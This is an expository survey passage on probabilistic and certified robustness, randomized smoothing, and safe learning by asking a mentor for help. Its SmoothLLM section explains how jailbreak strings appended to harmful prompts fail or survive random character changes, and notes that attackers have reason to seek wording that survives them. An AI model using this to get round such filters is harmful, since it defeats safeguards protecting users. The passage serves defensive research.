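Robey and colleagues also argued that probabilistic robustness can require far fewer training examples than adversarial robustness. For any ρ₀ below 1/2, they constructed a class of rules for which the number of examples needed for adversarial robustness grows like log(1/ρ₀). A constant number is enough for probabilistic robustness when ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀.

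Raman and colleagues showed that this advantage is not general. For every ρ below 1, there is a class with VC dimension at most 1 in which no proper learner can reliably achieve probabilistic robustness, however many examples it is given. A proper learner must return a rule from the class, as training a network of a fixed design usually does. Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved the corresponding result for adversarial robustness in 2019.

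The two results do not contradict each other, because each concerns specially constructed classes. The construction by Raman and colleagues relies on the sharp limit at ρ:

1. Choose many inputs that are far apart, all with the correct label +.
2. Let every rule in the class fail on the same fraction ρ of the perturbations of each input, so that it only just passes.
3. For each rule, choose some of the inputs and add a tiny extra region of failures near each of them. The rule now fails the test at those inputs.

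The extra regions of different rules don't overlap, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. But the inputs at which a rule fails can form any pattern, so the training examples give the learner no information about other inputs. A learner allowed to output a rule outside the class would answer + everywhere.

This suggests that the difficulty comes from the threshold, and Raman and colleagues describe ways to avoid it. One is to use the loss min(1, f/ρ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the local failure rate f goes from 0 to ρ. With this loss, every class with finite VC dimension is learnable by choosing the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data. When each error counts as 1, the loss equals the conditional value at risk that Robey and colleagues use in training.

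Another way is to allow the learner a local failure rate of up to ρ but compare it with the best rule that meets a stricter limit ρ*. The number of examples needed then grows like 1/(ρ − ρ*)². For ρ = 2% and ρ* = 1%, this factor is 10,000, so the theorem is more useful for showing that learning is possible than for planning how much data to collect.

The stricter limit can be zero, which means comparing the learner with the best adversarially robust rule. Ordinary adversarial training is then enough in theory, if it finds the rule with the fewest adversarial errors on the training data. The learner doesn't need to know the noise distribution.

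### Adversarial training as a rival

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial training also works better in practice. They compared 13 training methods, using 229 networks and seven image datasets. They concluded that adversarial training generally improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, and cautiously suggested that there may be little practical need for those specialized methods.

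This conclusion depends on which images are counted. Zhang and colleagues measure probabilistic robustness only on images that a network classifies correctly without noise. They object to Robey and colleagues' inclusion of misclassified images, because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer under noise is not robust in any useful sense. But Robey and colleagues' formula compares each answer with the correct label, so it already counts such answers as failures. Leaving out the misclassified images favors networks that misclassify many.

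The table gives results for one type of network on CIFAR-10. An image counts as robust if the network classifies at least 99% of its random perturbations correctly. The share of all images that are both correctly classified and robust is the accuracy without perturbation multiplied by the share of correctly classified images that are robust.

| Training method | Correct without perturbation | Correct under strongest attack | Robust, of correctly classified images | Correct and robust, of all images | Seconds per pass through the data |
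|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 3 |
| With uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 3 |
| Robey and colleagues | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 61 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 30 |
| Adversarial, with KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 160 |

(AT-PR is a hybrid method that looks for the failing perturbation with the largest region of other failures around it, then trains the network on that one.)

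Adversarial training does best among correctly classified images, but adding random noise during training, the simplest method, does best among all images. The count over all images is more relevant to someone who wants a right answer under noise, because stability doesn't improve a wrong answer.

Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when the noise is stronger than expected. The noise in the table changes each colour value by up to 0.03 of its range. At 0.12, the PGD-trained network correctly classifies 94.9% of the perturbed versions of images it originally got right, compared with 70.5% for the network trained with random noise. Even after multiplying these rates by each network's accuracy on unperturbed images, the PGD-trained network leads by about 79.5% to 66.4%. At 0.08, the network trained with random noise is still ahead on this combined measure, by 85.6% to 82.1%.

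The benchmark also casts doubt on the advantage Robey and colleagues reported for their method. In their tests, it beat ordinary training by about 9 points on the share of robust images, but in the benchmark it scored 2 points lower. It also took twice as long as PGD training, although they had described it as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training. Different settings may explain both discrepancies, since the amount of computation depends heavily on how many perturbations the method draws for each image.

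### Choosing the noise and the limit

All these figures are for a known noise distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead considers a set of possible distributions and defines robustness as the lowest probability of a correct answer under any of them. If the set contains every distribution on the allowed perturbations, this definition is equivalent to adversarial robustness, because a distribution can put all its probability on one failing perturbation.

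To look for a bad distribution, they train a small network that generates noise from a mixture of bell curves. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255, one network classified 97% of images with uniform noise correctly, but only 76% with the learned noise. A strong attack reduced this to zero. (All three figures are for images that the network classified correctly without noise.)

Wang and colleagues' estimates are not guaranteed lower bounds, although they call them conservative. The search may miss the worst distribution, and it did so in their experiments. When the noise had to be the same for every image, the search lowered accuracy to 73%. When the noise could depend on the image, the search lowered accuracy only to 84%, even though it could have used the same noise as before. The true minimum for image-dependent noise is therefore at most about 73%.

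The limit ρ also needs justification. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that it makes robustness harder to interpret. A finite sample can show only with some confidence that the local failure rate is below ρ, so the guarantee concerns the probability of a probability.

How small ρ should be depends on how often the noise changes. If the local failure rate is 1%, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, each with fresh independent noise, makes a mistake about every three seconds on average. Someone who can submit the same input repeatedly has a 95% chance of at least one failure within 300 attempts. A limit of 1%, as in the experiments on CIFAR-10, is therefore weak protection when the same input can be tried many times.

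Much smaller limits on the failure rate are harder to check. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) notes that the error of a random-sampling estimate depends on the number of samples, not the number of dimensions. But showing with 95% confidence that the local failure rate at one input is below 10^-6 still takes about three million samples without a failure.

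Zhao's survey describes methods that need fewer samples than simple random sampling. One of them, adaptive multi-level splitting, breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare events. It keeps the perturbations that bring the system closest to failure, generates new ones around them and repeats. If a tenth of the perturbations pass each of six stages, the estimated failure rate is 10^-6, and a few thousand samples may be enough. The method only works if it can explore all the ways the system might fail, which simple random sampling doesn't require.

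Almost all the methods in Zhao's survey are for image classifiers, and Zhao lists generative AI among the open problems. A 2024 study tests text-to-image systems by randomly changing characters in a prompt and comparing the images generated before and after. Specifying a language model by its local failure rate would require a distribution over similar prompts and a test for whether an answer is a failure. Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities, which average over a model's random answers to one fixed prompt. A local failure rate would also have to average over nearby prompts. The choice of distribution matters here too, because a model that handles random typing errors may still fail when a user rewords the request.

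## Who supplies the noise, and can an adversary get round it?

A smoothed guarantee depends on the order of moves: the adversary chooses an input first, and chance draws the noise afterwards. In the example on the unit interval, noise over a window of width 0.01 kept the expected cost at about 101, although inputs in the bad stretch take 10^9 steps. The adversary could do more damage under other rules:

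- If the adversary sees the noise in advance, they can cancel it, and the cost is 10^9 again.
- If the adversary can move the input by up to 10^-5 after the noise, they reach the bad stretch whenever the noise leaves the input within 10^-5 of it. This happens up to 0.2% of the time, so the expected cost rises to about 2 million. A final move of a thousandth of the window's width makes the input 20,000 times as expensive.
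- If the adversary can retry against fresh noise, each attempt has the same small chance of success, and only the number of attempts matters. If the system reuses the same noise, the bad inputs stay in fixed places and the adversary can search for them by trial and error.

When a system adds the noise itself, as some linear programming solvers do, its designers can ensure that the adversary chooses an input before the system draws the noise, as the analysis assumes. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, set out the usual conditions for classifiers. The adversary may know the model and the original input, but the system draws new random numbers for every query after the adversary has chosen. The system therefore has no permanent secret to protect, but it needs a sound source of random numbers. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in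 *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that a faulty source can badly distort a classifier's robustness guarantee and still pass standard randomness tests.

### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. This vote turns the original, or base, classifier into a new, smoothed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the best possible general guarantee for the smoothed classifier in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

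Suppose the base classifier answers "cat" on a fraction p of all noisy copies of a picture, where p is more than 1/2. The smoothed classifier then answers "cat" for every input whose distance from that picture is less than

s × Φ^-1(p)

This distance is the certified radius. Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z, and Φ^-1 is its inverse. (Φ is unrelated to the density bound φ.) For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ^-1(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

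The proof looks for the base classifier that would be easiest to fool:

1. An adversary shifts the picture by a distance r. This shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount.
2. All we know about the base classifier is that it answers "cat" on a fraction p of the original cloud. Among all classifiers with this property, we want the one that answers "cat" least often on the shifted cloud. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift.
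3. That boundary is at distance s × Φ^-1(p) from the original picture, and the shift brings the picture closer to it by r. The share of "cat" answers falls to Φ(Φ^-1(p) − r/s), which is above one half as long as r is less than the certified radius.

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves "cat" with at least 90.8% of the votes. The proof assumes nothing else about the base classifier, which can be a neural network of any size. The guaranteed radius can't be made larger using p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond it.

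Smoothed analysis leaves the algorithm as it is and averages its performance over noise in the input. Randomized smoothing changes the classifier, and the certificate then covers every perturbation within the radius, including the most harmful one. Both rely on averaging to remove sharp peaks. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the certificate from the fact that Φ^-1(p) changes by at most 1/s per unit of distance, where p is the probability of a given label under Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. A smoothed classifier can therefore give only a small radius, or none, for inputs close to a change of label.

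The base classifier may still fail under attack, as networks trained with random noise do, but the perturbations that cause it to fail are too rare among the noisy copies to decide the vote.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and calculate a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
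3. If this limit is above 1/2, return the answer and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the data show only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The largest possible radius is therefore about 2.5s for 1,000 copies, 3.2s for 10,000 and 3.8s for 100,000.

A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, but an adversary can exploit this by moving an input close to a tie, where a small sample can't identify the winner. The classifier then abstains, which may be all the adversary wants. On ordinary photographs, the classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

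### Accuracy and cost today

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. The table shows results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last three columns come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025).

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, best s | Recent method, s = 0.5 | Recent method, s = 1 | Noise level chosen per image |
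|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1 | 37% | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

The recent method uses a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images) to remove much of the noise before passing the image to a large classifier. With s = 0.5 it can't certify a radius of 2, because 10,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 1.6. Doubling the noise raises this limit but lowers accuracy at radius 0 from 74.4% to 56.0%.

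Sun and colleagues therefore let a second smoothed classifier choose the noise level for each image. The certificate stays valid if the chosen level is the same for every input within the radius, and they certify this in the same way. But in this test, a fixed noise level of s = 0.5 did slightly better than the chosen levels at every radius up to 1.5.

A perturbation of length 1 is small for a photograph. It could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The noise is far larger, with a typical length of 194 when s = 0.5 and the photograph has about 150,000 colour values.

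The main drawback is computation time. On the small images of CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per image with 10,000 copies and a fixed noise level, and 23 seconds with their own method. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid most of this work by running the full certificate only on a few hundred ordinary inputs, which they use to set a threshold. A new input passes if the model is confident enough on a single noisy copy. To guarantee an error rate of 5% under perturbations of length 0.14, using noise with s = 0.5, the threshold must keep the error rate on unperturbed inputs below about 2.7%, which is Φ(Φ^-1(0.05) − 0.14/0.5).

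With 50 more copies to choose the label, this takes 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000. For one ImageNet classifier, certified accuracy at radius 0.14 fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. The guarantee is also weaker, because it ensures only that, on average, at most 5% of all inputs pass even though a perturbation has changed the answer. If 56% of inputs pass, as in this test, up to 9% of those could have a changed answer. The guarantee also assumes that the original input is drawn at random, even though the adversary picks the perturbation, so an adversary who can concentrate on a vulnerable class of images may succeed more often.

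### Noise added to prompts

Text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise, but a system can change characters at random. SmoothLLM, a defence that Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several altered copies of a prompt, gives each to a language model and checks whether each answer is harmful. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority. The defence targets attacks that add a specially constructed string of characters to a harmful request.

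The original certificate assumed that such an attack always fails once k or more characters of the string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that success rates decline gradually instead. They assume only that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes.

In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and each copy changes 24 characters at random. They take k = 6 and ε = 0.05. At least six of the changes fall in the added string 97.8% of the time, so the attack fails on a given copy with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. A majority vote over three copies raises this to 98.6%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies, which raises it to more than 99.99% by the same formula.

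These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker can't see the random numbers or adjust the string while the system is processing the copies.
- The value of ε applies to the attack in question. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimated it from two kinds of attack on two models with 7 billion parameters, and one kind survived changes better than the other.
- ε holds for each added string, but the measured success rates are averages. If one string in twenty always survived the changes, the average would still be 5%, and no number of copies would stop that string.

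The certificate for images holds no matter how the adversary finds a perturbation. The result here depends on an assumption about the attack itself, and an attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to look for wording that survives random changes. So the result is closer to a forecast for familiar attacks than to a guarantee against all short changes.

Certificates of the stronger kind exist for text classifiers. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested one on news articles in four categories. The adversary was allowed to insert, delete or replace tokens (words or parts of words). Certified accuracy was 91.0% with no edits, 75.2% with two and 14.5% with five. Rewording a single sentence can easily take more than five edits.

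### When the world supplies the noise

Anyone who relies on measurement errors or other natural variation for a guarantee has to justify the value of s or σ. This applies even to learning algorithms that don't need to know the base distribution, such as Liu and Roy's, because σ still appears in their regret bounds.

Engineers who certify hardware random number generators must similarly show that no output is too likely, which is the discrete version of a density bound. The US standard for these devices requires both a statistical estimate and an account of how the source produces its randomness (Hall, 2021). Reviewers at NIST, the agency behind the standard, do not accept a calculation from sample frequencies without a reason to think the sample is representative.

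An acceptable account of the noise might start from physics. The security company PQShield (2022) describes a model in which heat causes Gaussian variation in the timing of a circuit. The model and the measurements that support it justify an estimate of how random the output is. A camera sensor might allow a similar argument for s. It is harder to see what would justify a value of s for the costs in a timetable or the requests that people send to a chatbot.

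Statistical tests alone can be misleading. According to the presentation *Care and Feeding of SP800-90B*, combining the outputs of a few perfectly regular oscillators produces a signal that passes most of them but contains no randomness.

A finite sample also cannot confirm that a density bound holds. Suppose someone scatters 10^12 points at random over [0, 1], keeps them secret and draws every input from them. No density bound holds, because each point has positive probability. But in 100,000 draws, the chance that any point appears twice is only about 0.5%. Without a repetition, the sample looks exactly like one from the uniform distribution, for which φ = 1.

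Samples can reveal a violation of a density bound but can't prove that the bound holds. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes the same asymmetry for other properties. For example, one can conclude with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because further peaks could be too narrow to detect.

A weaker test may be enough if the inputs that cause failure form a set with a simple shape. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies tests that compare a distribution with a reference only on a limited class of events. With a million independent samples, one can estimate the probability of every interval on a line to within about 0.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This could confirm that no interval of width 0.01 has a probability far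 above what it should be, but the proof for 2-opt uses intervals many orders of magnitude narrower, for which this error is too large.

Correlated errors can weaken the guarantee or remove it. If the same error is added to every edge length, it cancels out of the gain ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − ℓ₃ − ℓ₄ in the 2-opt proof, and the worst case returns, however large the error is. The errors don't have to be completely independent, because the proof still works if each length has a density of at most φ once all the others are known. But if many Gaussian errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of each, once the others are known, is only about a tenth of the original, so φ is about ten times as high.

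Correlation can also make noise more realistic. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) added noise to the recorded paths of cars before predicting where the cars would go, in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. Independent errors in each position can produce turns that no car could make, so the researchers also added noise to the control inputs, such as acceleration, and calculated the path from those.

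Control noise is more realistic than position noise, but it is not always the better defence. For a model called ADAPT, on data from a driving simulator, attacks that moved the path by up to 1 metre caused an average error of 2.95 metres. At the lowest noise level, position noise reduced this to 2.72 metres and control noise to 1.43. For another model, Trajectron++, on data from German roundabouts, position noise worked better unless the model had also trained with noise. When there was no attack, both kinds of noise raised Trajectron++'s error from 0.12 metres to at least 0.30.

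The assumption of natural noise fits text least well, because a person who types a prompt can choose every character. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 1/20 under the base distribution, given the tokens before it, then σ must be about 10^-65 to allow someone to submit exactly that text. The bound p/σ is then useless, so a guarantee for prompts has to rely on noise the system adds or on limits to what people can submit.

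### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate shows that the answer stays the same for nearby inputs, but not that the answer is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. A classifier that answers "cat" with probability 0.75 on every input would have a certificate of radius 0.34 everywhere for s = 0.5. An input that an adversary has already altered can also have a certificate for the wrong answer.

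A certificate can rule out a successful attack without detecting one. Suppose an adversary can move an input by at most r, and the input that arrives has a certified radius larger than r. The original input then lies within that radius, so it would have received the same answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard way to use a certificate. A certificate proves very little by itself, so its radius must be compared with a limit on the adversary.

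The original answer may still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that certifying correctness requires knowing the true label at the time of prediction. Certified accuracy partly addresses this problem because it counts only test images with correct answers. If new images come from the same distribution, a certified accuracy of 52% at radius 1 means that about half of them get a correct answer that no perturbation shorter than 1 can change.

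Setting a realistic limit on the adversary is harder. The usual certificates cover changes within a given straight-line distance, or radius, but an adversary may prefer to rotate a picture or change every pixel slightly. For an ImageNet photograph, a radius of 1 covers a change to all the colour values only if each changes by less than 0.0026 of its range, less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Cullen and colleagues recommend developing certificates for more kinds of change. They also warn that an attacker can use certificates to rule out places to search, so only trusted users should see the certificates.

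*LipNeXt* (2026) raises another objection, that even an error rate below 0.1% makes randomized smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. It instead uses a network whose scores can't change too fast as the input changes. If moving the input by a distance r changes the list of scores by at most L × r, the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2 is a safe radius. Computing this radius takes a single run of the network and involves no sampling error. But in the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the best network of this kind had a certified accuracy of only 41.2% on ImageNet at radius 0.14, compared with 56.1% for randomized smoothing with an older and much smaller network.

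The error rate may be the less serious problem. If all the noisy copies get the same answer, reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. The time it takes to run the copies is harder to avoid in a system that has to respond quickly.

Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. They support this concern by analogy with privacy technology, where companies can use formal guarantees as advertising, but offer no observations of people who use certified classifiers. A certificate also doesn't cover other attacks, such as tampering with the training data, so a user who treats it as complete protection could end up less secure than before.

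## Can an agent avoid catastrophe when its inputs are only partly adversarial?

An error rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for a single answer. But if an agent takes 10,000 steps and each carries a 0.1% risk of an irreversible mistake, its chance of making no such mistake is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. To raise that chance to 99%, it has to keep the average risk per step to about one in a million.

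Ordinary regret bounds don't ensure that an agent avoids catastrophe, because the total number of mistakes can keep growing while the average per round shrinks. A learner whose regret after T rounds is √T may make 100 more mistakes than the best rule in 10,000 rounds, and 1,000 more in a million. If each of these extra mistakes has a 5% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving them all is 0.6% after 10,000 rounds and about 5 × 10^-23 after a million, even though the regret per round falls from 1% to 0.1%.

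Most learning algorithms learn which actions are dangerous by trying them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can ask someone instead.

### Survival as a product

In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x, which n numbers describe. It either takes an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs of all rounds gives the probability of surviving to the end, so the regret is

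(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

where both products use the inputs that the agent meets. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues want both the expected regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question to approach zero as T grows. The agent knows T in advance and is more cautious from the start if the run is longer, so this doesn't mean that the danger fades during a run. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect. If the mentor would survive with probability 90%, an agent with a regret of 1% survives with probability 89%.

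The agent also needs some way to apply old advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that for any two inputs x and x′,

|payoff at x of the mentor's action for x − payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′)

If L = 1 and the mentor braked in a situation at distance 0.01 from the current one, braking now is at most one percentage point riskier than doing what the mentor would do.

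### Why a mentor is not enough

Even with these assumptions, an agent that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. Plaut and colleagues prove this for inputs drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], so restricting the adversary's choice of inputs does not by itself prevent catastrophe.

In their construction, the adversary cuts the interval into equal sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right there. The right action is safe throughout the section. The wrong one is safe only at the edges and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is half the section's width if L = 1.

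Suppose there are a million rounds and 2,000 sections, and the agent can ask 1,000 questions. An answer in one section doesn't help in the others, so the agent has to guess in at least 1,000 sections. About 500,000 inputs fall in those sections, and the agent gets about 250,000 of them wrong. Each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 8,000. These risks add up to about 31, so the probability of survival is roughly e^-31, or 3 × 10^-14.

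More sections do not always help the adversary. With a million sections, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 4 million, so an agent that is wrong every time still has about a 78% chance of surviving. The adversary needs many more sections than the agent has questions, but far fewer than there are rounds.

The construction works because the mentor's policy can follow any pattern of coin tosses. The VC dimension of the class of possible policies equals the number of sections, which grows with T. A positive result therefore requires restricting this class.

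Avoiding catastrophe also requires local generalization, or some substitute. Suppose the mentor takes one action inside a secret interval and the other everywhere else, and any departure is fatal. Such policies have a VC dimension of only 2. But if the secret interval is one of 30,000 equal sections, an agent that asks 1,000 questions has only about a 3% chance of finding it, while about 33 of a million random inputs fall inside it.

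### An algorithm that knows when to ask

Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's. Either this class has finite VC dimension d and the inputs are σ-smooth, or it has finite Littlestone dimension d and the adversary may choose any inputs. With two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Replace the class with a finite cover and give every policy in it the same weight.
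2. In each round, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, whatever the input is. After each such answer, lower the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
3. In the other rounds, pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights, as Hedge does, and see which action it proposes.
4. Search a list of earlier inputs for which the mentor chose that same action. If none is within distance r, ask the mentor, follow the advice and add the input to the list. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

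For a million rounds and inputs described by one number, the probability in step 2 is 10% and r is 0.0001. Step 4 ignores inputs where the mentor chose the other action, because the mentor braking in a nearby case is no evidence that accelerating is safe.

The expected regret is at most of order

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

and the expected number of questions is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + D^n), where D is the largest distance between two inputs. Both the regret and the rate of asking therefore go to zero. With finite Littlestone dimension, the same bounds hold without σ.

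The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits the cost of each. If the agent takes a proposed action without asking, the mentor chose that action for some input within distance r, so the extra risk is at most Lr. The probability of survival can't fall by more than the sum of these extra risks. In the one-dimensional example, the agent makes on the order of 100 mistakes at a cost of 0.0001 each, which gives a regret of about 1%. (This takes d, L and σ as 1 and leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.)

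The distance test doesn't trigger too many questions either. If it triggers one even though the proposed action was right, the input is more than r away from every earlier input of this kind with the same answer. An interval of length 1 has room for only about 10,000 such inputs per action. The test's other questions come from wrong proposals, which the weights already limit.

### Where smoothness enters the proof

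Smoothness is needed only to limit the number of wrong proposals. The mentor's policy and the policy that approximates it in the cover may disagree on a region that has probability ε under the base distribution. In each round, a σ-smooth adversary's input falls in that region with probability at most ε/σ. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, smoothness is unnecessary because some finite cover contains an exact match for the mentor's policy on any sequence of T inputs.

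*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler proof of this step. The proof needs no coupling argument, because only the mentor's policy has to stay close to its stand-in, and the adversary has to choose that policy before the first round. With ε = 1/T, the policy and its stand-in differ in at most 1/σ rounds on average.

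A learner that gets an answer in every round then makes at most on the order of d log T + 1/σ mistakes. The earlier bound multiplies d log T by 1/σ instead of adding the two. For d = 10, σ = 0.01 and T = 1 million rounds, the sum is about 240 and the product about 14,000.

The new algorithm does not require σ as an input. If σ were given, the algorithm could use a finer cover with ε = σ/T. The stand-in would then differ from the mentor's policy in at most one round on average, and d ln(1/σ) would replace 1/σ in the bound.

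For some classes, local generalization makes smoothness unnecessary. In ordinary online learning, an adversary can defeat any learner of thresholds by bisection, but this brings the inputs ever closer to the threshold, where local generalization makes mistakes almost harmless. Plaut and colleagues (2024) describe an algorithm that divides the interval into short buckets, asks one question in each, and splits any bucket that receives many inputs. With L = 1 and a million rounds, it can keep the regret below 0.4% with at most about 158,000 questions, even if the adversary picks every input exactly. They left open whether finite VC dimension is always enough against such an adversary.

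### What the assumptions mean for a real system

The bounds improve very slowly when many numbers describe each input. In the 2025 version, the regret and the rate of asking both fall like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows how many rounds the power of T in each bound takes to fall to 10%, ignoring the other factors.

| Numbers per input (n) | Regret, 2024 | Rate of asking, 2024 | Both, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
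| 1 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^4 |
| 2 | 10^5 | 10^10 | 10^6 |
| 10 | 10^21 | 10^42 | 10^22 |

Even with n = 2, a car that made ten decisions a second would complete its first million decisions in 28 hours and ask for help about once a second on average. It would ask this often because its questions have to cover the whole space of inputs. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data would considerably reduce the need for questions.

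The mentor has to answer before the agent acts, and the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

Whether local generalization holds depends on how situations are represented as numbers. In the 2025 paper's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a representation that records only size may violate the assumption, and a better one has to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this representation or the value of L, but it has to measure distances in the representation correctly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar input. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem.

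The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. Like Hedge in ordinary online learning, the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in an enormous cover of that class, so it isn't practical in this form.

Smoothness is a demanding assumption for a moving agent, because its next input usually resembles the last one. Suppose ten numbers describe a robot's state, and its next state is uniformly random within a window that covers 1% of the range of each. Then σ is 10^-20 relative to the uniform distribution, and the 2025 bound, which includes a 1/σ term, gives no information before about 10^440 steps. Knowing σ and using the finer cover would remove most of this problem, but samples alone can't confirm a value of σ. Classes with finite Littlestone dimension don't require one, but even thresholds on an interval have infinite Littlestone dimension.

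### Reward as well as survival

The 2024 model compares the agent with the mentor on the inputs the agent meets, which can hide a disaster. Suppose one action leads to a state called Heaven, with high reward forever, and another leads to Hell, with low reward forever. Once the agent is in Hell, all actions are equally bad, so it does as well as anyone could.

The 2025 paper instead lets the agent and the mentor start in the same state and then follow separate trajectories. The setting is a Markov decision process in which some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. If the reward is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of about T.

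Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm with a low enough regret in the catastrophe problem also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any changes:

- The algorithm never sees the payoffs, so its regret bound R holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.
- One such function is the probability that the next state belongs to some chosen set. Applying the bound to functions of this kind shows that, at any time, the agent's probability of being in a given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most R.
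- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in states costs the agent at most R per round. The difference in actions costs at most another R in total. The regret is therefore at most (T + 1)R.

Ignoring other factors, R is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the total regret grows more slowly than T. This is again an ordinary regret bound, but it now counts the lasting effects of every mistake. The proof requires the transition probabilities to satisfy local generalization too. The version for finite VC dimension also requires the next state to be σ-smooth whatever the agent does.

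### An adversary who sometimes takes over

A σ-smooth adversary has limited influence over every input, whereas another kind of partly random adversary has full control only some of the time. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) studies a setting where, with probability α, an adversary's action replaces the one the agent chose, as when somebody suddenly pushes a robot.

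Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward for action a in state s plus the discounted value of the state that follows. If both sides play as well as possible, the value of state s is

V(s) = (1 − α) × (highest Q(s, a) over all actions) + α × (lowest Q(s, a) over all actions)

Only one of the two choices takes effect, so they don't interact. Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent therefore has a best policy with no randomness, and that it doesn't matter which side commits to a policy first. Neither result has to hold in their second model, where the executed action is a blend of the two choices. The adversary can then tailor its part to an action it expects, so the agent may have to randomize.

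Suppose a robot can take a narrow path of 10 steps, where one push makes it fall, or a wide path of 20 steps, where it falls only if pushed twice in a row. With α = 0.1, it falls from the narrow path with probability 65% and from the wide path with probability at most 19%. If falling is bad enough, the robust policy takes the wide path.

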